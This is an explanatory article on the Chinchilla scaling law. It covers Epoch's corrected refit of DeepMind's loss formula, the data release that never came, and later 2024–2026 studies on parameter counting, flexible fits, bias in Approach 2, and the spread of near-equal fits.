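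The correction also changes the formula's predictions about further scaling. Chinchilla's loss above E is 0.227 with the unrounded values but 0.157 with Epoch's, which leaves less to gain from more parameters and text. If a developer increased Chinchilla's budget tenfold and divided it optimally, the best achievable loss would fall by 0.067 according to the unrounded fit and by 0.053 according to Epoch's. Almost all of the drop from 0.227 to 0.157 is in the data penalty, which is nearly halved. With DeepMind's printed values, about two thirds of Chinchilla's loss above E came from limited text, but with Epoch's, the penalties for limited text and limited model size are almost equal. This weakens arguments from the printed formula that a lack of text was holding language models back more than their size was.

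Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher also shrinks, from 0.046 with the unrounded values to 0.026. Besiroglu and colleagues warned on Epoch's website that many results based on the old values, including some of Epoch's own, might need revising.

### The promised correction and data release

Besiroglu wrote on 16 May 2024 that the DeepMind authors planned to update their results and release the data. There is no public sign that they have done either. In June 2026, the preprint by Hoffmann and colleagues still had only one version, submitted on 29 March 2022, and Epoch's page on the replication mentioned no correction or release.

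Researchers with good reason to use the original data are also still working from Epoch's reconstruction. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, published in May 2026, lists its 245 Chinchilla runs as Epoch's digitization. In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei also cited Besiroglu and colleagues as the source of their Chinchilla data, although Frei works at Google DeepMind and Mlodozeniec did the research as a student there. It seems unlikely that DeepMind released the data somewhere these researchers overlooked.

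The preprint therefore still gives β as 0.28 without a correction, and anyone who uses its formula will get 93 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget. DeepMind trained more than 400 models, so at least 155 runs are missing from the reconstruction, and nobody outside the company can check whether including them would change Epoch's fit. The original records might also show why the five outliers had high losses.

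## What later studies found in the same data, 2024 to 2026

Epoch's replication involved no new training runs, but Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) trained their own models for *Resolving discrepancies in compute-optimal scaling of language models*. They started from the setup of Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised putting most extra compute into larger models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Porian's team found that three differences explained the gap between Kaplan's scaling law and Chinchilla's. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the model's last layer, used a warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its peak) that was too long for small models, and not tuned the optimizer separately for each scale. After correcting all three, Porian and colleagues got results that agreed with Chinchilla's.

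Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws* (2024) traced much of the gap to another omission by Kaplan and colleagues, who hadn't counted embedding parameters. These make up the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and they account for over a third of the parameters in DeepMind's smallest model but only 1 per cent in its largest.

Such an omission can inflate the allocation exponent a. Suppose the best model size grows 100-fold when compute grows 10,000-fold, an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses 90 per cent of the smallest model and almost nothing of the largest, model size seems to grow 1,000-fold and the compute calculated from it 100,000-fold. The apparent exponent is then 0.6.

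*On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports the same effect in small two-layer transformers. Excluding embedding parameters gave an a of 0.742, close to Kaplan's 0.73, while including them made N and D grow at nearly equal rates. The result didn't require changing the learning rate schedule, which counts against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, at least for such shallow models.

### The sizes of DeepMind's models

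These new runs support growing parameters and tokens at similar rates. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on how DeepMind counted parameters, and in September 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues showed that its count was ambiguous. An appendix to the Chinchilla paper lists the size and layer dimensions of 50 models. A standard formula gives the size from the dimensions:

N ≈ V × d + n × (4 × d × k × h + 2 × d × f)

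V is the number of distinct tokens, d the width of the model, n the number of layers, h the number of attention heads, k the size of each head and f the width of the feed-forward layers. The formula gives a size below the listed one for every model, by 7.4 per cent on average and 15.2 per cent at most. Replacing the 4 in the formula with a 5 reproduces the listed size for 44 of the 50 models and reduces the largest mismatch to 8.7 per cent.

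The 4 stands for four weight matrices in each attention layer. Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain why there would be a fifth, but a likely reason is that Chinchilla shares Gopher's architecture, which needs an extra matrix of that size to encode the distance between tokens. If so, most of the listed sizes are right, and the standard formula doesn't describe these models.

The choice of model sizes barely affects the fit, and the optimum stays near 20 tokens per parameter in each case. The ratio falls slightly as compute grows, by 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase with the listed sizes and by 0.6 with the standard formula. Epoch's exponents also imply a slow decline of about 6 per cent per tenfold increase in compute.

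Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes in four ways and repeated the fit. Multiplying every size by the same factor c did little harm because A can grow by a factor of c^α, which keeps the penalty A/N^α the same. α doesn't change, so the trend in the optimal ratio doesn't either, but the ratio itself is multiplied by about 1/c. A 15 per cent error would turn 20 tokens per parameter into about 17 or 23. This calculation holds the token counts fixed, so it doesn't cover a mistake in reading sizes off DeepMind's figure, which would also change D.

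Adding the same number to every model's parameter count did more harm, because it changes small models by a larger proportion, and the smallest has 42 million parameters by the standard formula. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while β showed no clear trend. With Epoch's β of 0.366, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters would halve with each tenfold increase in compute at the low value of α, and rise by more than a third at the high value. Subtracting a constant resembles leaving out the embedding parameters, and subtracting about 40 million raises a to about 0.65, much of the way to Kaplan's value.

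Systematically stretching or squeezing the model sizes on a logarithmic scale also changes the trend. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the ratio of each size to the geometric mean to a power s, which gave an α of about 0.35/s. With s = 1.1, a tenfold difference in size becomes 12.6-fold, and the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters falls by about 15 per cent per tenfold increase in compute, instead of 6 per cent. The axis error that Derek Jones suspected in Epoch's extraction would cause this kind of distortion, but s would differ from 1 by only about 0.01.

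Random errors mainly widened the intervals, though large errors also raised the estimated ratio. Overturning the Chinchilla result would therefore take much larger distortions than the known discrepancies, so parameter counting is probably not a serious threat to it.

### The formula and more flexible fits

Schaeffer and colleagues assumed the loss formula was correct, but the January 2026 paper *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tested it on Epoch's 240 runs. The researchers first refitted the formula, nearly matching Epoch's values, and then fitted the same runs with a small neural network and with kernel regression, which predicts a run's loss from runs with similar N and D. They trained each method on 80 per cent of the runs, predicted the losses of the rest, and averaged the errors over 20 random splits.

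Both flexible methods had almost half the formula's mean squared error on the held-out runs. A flexible method can always reduce its error on the runs it was fitted to, but that alone doesn't reduce its error on held-out runs. The formula must therefore miss some real pattern in the data, even with the best possible values of its five parameters.

The benefit of extra text may depend on model size. The formula does not allow for this, because the data penalty B/D^β is the same for every N. When the researchers fitted a separate curve in D for each model size, the mean squared error fell from 4.77 × 10^−4 to 7.76 × 10^−5, reducing the typical error in loss from 0.022 to 0.009. Apart from some outliers, β ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 across model sizes.

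That variation is weak evidence of a real effect. With 240 runs and about 50 model sizes, each curve fits three unknowns to about five points on average. An error of 0.009 is also about how precisely Epoch could read losses from the colours in the figure, so some of these curves are probably fitting noise.

Epoch's parameters are thus the best values for an approximate formula. Epoch's standard errors don't account for the error in that approximation, because a bootstrap varies the runs but keeps the formula fixed. The researchers also found that the fitted values were sensitive to the range of data they included, and the bootstrap doesn't measure that uncertainty either.

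The approximation affects the advice on allocation less. With the neural network, the optimal N grew as C^0.482, compared with C^0.513 for the formula. Both are close to equal growth in parameters and data, but 0.482 is about halfway between Epoch's exponent and the 0.457 from DeepMind's fit, so it doesn't support one over the other. The researchers also had to trim the range of compute by hand in almost every such analysis.

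They recommend replacing the formula with neural network regression. This is sensible for filling gaps between runs, but there is no good reason to trust a network's predictions far outside the range of those runs. Developers planning a run as far outside the data as Chinchilla was still need some kind of power law.

### Approach 2 as a check on Approach 3

Part of Epoch's case was that its fit agrees with Approaches 1 and 2. In March 2026, Czech, Xu and colleagues showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that Approach 2 can miss the optimum even on noise-free losses calculated from a known formula.

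Approach 2 fits a parabola to the loss at each compute budget, plotted against the logarithm of N. Let w be ln(N/N_opt), the distance from the best size. At a fixed budget the loss formula becomes

L = E + P × e^(−αw) + Q × e^(βw)

where P and Q are the parameter and data penalties at the optimum. The slope is zero there, so αP = βQ. The second derivative is then αP(α + β) and the third is αP(β² − α²). Dividing the third by the second leaves β − α, which measures how lopsided the curve is. A parabola is always symmetrical, so its lowest point is in the right place when α = β and slightly off when they differ. The error is the same factor at every budget. It leaves the exponent a intact but shifts every predicted size and token count.

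Czech and colleagues calculated that, with DeepMind's printed exponents and model sizes ranging from 1/16 to 16 times the optimum, Approach 2 underestimates the best number of tokens by 5.1 per cent. The error is roughly proportional to the difference between α and β. Epoch's exponents are only 0.018 apart, so with them Approach 2 would overestimate the number by less than 2 per cent. Both errors are far too small to explain why, at Gopher's budget, Approach 2 gave 63 billion parameters and DeepMind's Approach 3 gave 40 billion, so Epoch's argument holds despite this bias, whichever exponents are right.

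Off-centre runs are a bigger problem, and they cause errors even when α = β. A team has to guess the best model size before choosing which models to train. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, Approach 2 gets the level wrong. If that factor changes as budgets grow, Approach 2 also gets the exponent wrong, and the error increases with extrapolation. Czech and colleagues see signs of both patterns in published curves, including Chinchilla's.

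They measure a poor allocation by the share of its compute budget that it wastes, compared with the smallest budget that could reach the same loss. Extrapolated to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, Approach 2's allocation for the Chinchilla data wasted 37.9 per cent, judged by an Approach 3 fit to the unfiltered data. Removing off-centre runs and budgets with too little curvature reduced this to 12.5 per cent, which is still about as much as DeepMind's unrounded Approach 3 values waste, judged by the Epoch fit.

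The Approach 3 fit used as the standard is also uncertain. To check their software, Czech and colleagues fitted the loss formula to the 217 reconstructed runs below 10^21 FLOP. The table compares two of their results with Epoch's. The exponents a and the optimal ratios at Chinchilla's compute are calculated from the printed parameters.

| Fit | Runs | E | α | β | a | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
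| Epoch, without the five outliers | 240 | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.513 | 18 |
| Epoch, all runs | 245 | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.567 | 6 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error | 217 | 1.91 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.566 | 6 |
| Czech and colleagues, Huber loss | 217 | 1.83 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.557 | 7 |

Czech and colleagues don't say whether their 217 runs include the five outliers, but the close match with Epoch's fit to all 245 suggests that the runs do. The match also suggests that the exponents in Epoch's appendix are right and the a of 0.512 printed beside them is a mistake. The choice of runs moves the optimum from 18 tokens per parameter to 6 or 7, far more than the three versions of the model sizes did.

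Agreement with Approach 2 is therefore weaker support for the Epoch fit than it seemed in 2024. Agreement with Approach 1 still gives the fit some support, because that method uses no parabola. Approach 1 put the optimal model size at Gopher's compute budget at 67 billion parameters, compared with 72 billion from the Epoch fit. But it used many of the same training runs, so the agreement is more a check on consistency than independent confirmation. The case against DeepMind's Approach 3 values doesn't depend on either agreement, since those values fit the data worse and DeepMind has explained why.

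Czech and colleagues recommend Approach 3 over Approach 2 despite the problems with DeepMind's fit, and they offer a simpler way to carry it out. Once α and β are fixed, E, A and B enter the formula linearly, so ordinary least squares finds them exactly. The search then covers two unknowns instead of five. On one test problem, this reduced the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the fitting error from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11. The error had been flattest in the directions of A and B, which is why a search over all five unknowns can stop before finding their best values.

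The shortcut requires squared errors in the loss itself. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that it doesn't carry over directly to the Huber loss on logarithms, which extrapolates better in their informal experience. Approach 3 performed well in the simulations by Czech and colleagues even without the shortcut. When α = β and the runs were perfectly centred, Approach 2 had no bias, but the variance of its estimated exponent was still about eight times that of Approach 3.

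### Near-equal fits with different forecasts

In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how much the forecasts can differ among fits that match the data equally well. One of their four datasets contained 123 reconstructed Chinchilla runs at the nine budgets of Approach 2. For each dataset, they ran the standard Approach 3 search, then looked for other parameter values with the same fitting error or less. Of these, they kept the ones that predicted the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the largest training compute, with D fixed at 20N.

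The estimated compute needed to reach a target loss differed between the two extreme fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. The factor for the Chinchilla runs is therefore at least 14. Their largest budget is 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and 300 times that is 9 × 10^23, only slightly more than Chinchilla itself used. These factors are lower bounds, because a local search may miss the most extreme fits.

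Loss falls slowly with scale, so a 14-fold difference in compute corresponds to a much smaller disagreement about loss. Under Epoch's fit, giving Chinchilla 14 times as much compute and dividing it optimally between model size and training data would lower its loss by about 0.06, or 3 per cent.

Some of the range comes from poor optimization. The standard searches ended above the minimum fitting error, so more fits counted as equally good. The searches may have stopped early, as DeepMind's did, since Mlodozeniec and Frei don't describe rescaling their averaged error. Even a modest excess in error can change the result substantially. On Epoch's 240 runs, DeepMind's unrounded values had a fitting error only about a fifth higher than that of Epoch's fit, yet they imply 59 tokens per parameter, compared with 18 for Epoch's fit.

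Better optimization wouldn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei also generated ten artificial data points and fitted a simpler formula with three unknowns. Two fits with errors within 1 per cent of the proven minimum still differed by a factor of 75 in implied compute. But they had designed that example to be ambiguous, and they didn't have the computing budget to prove equally tight limits for the five-parameter formula, so we don't know how much of the range for the Chinchilla runs would remain after a perfect search. Because they fixed D at 20N, their range applies only to forecasts of loss. They didn't measure how much nearly equally good fits disagree about the best number of tokens per parameter.
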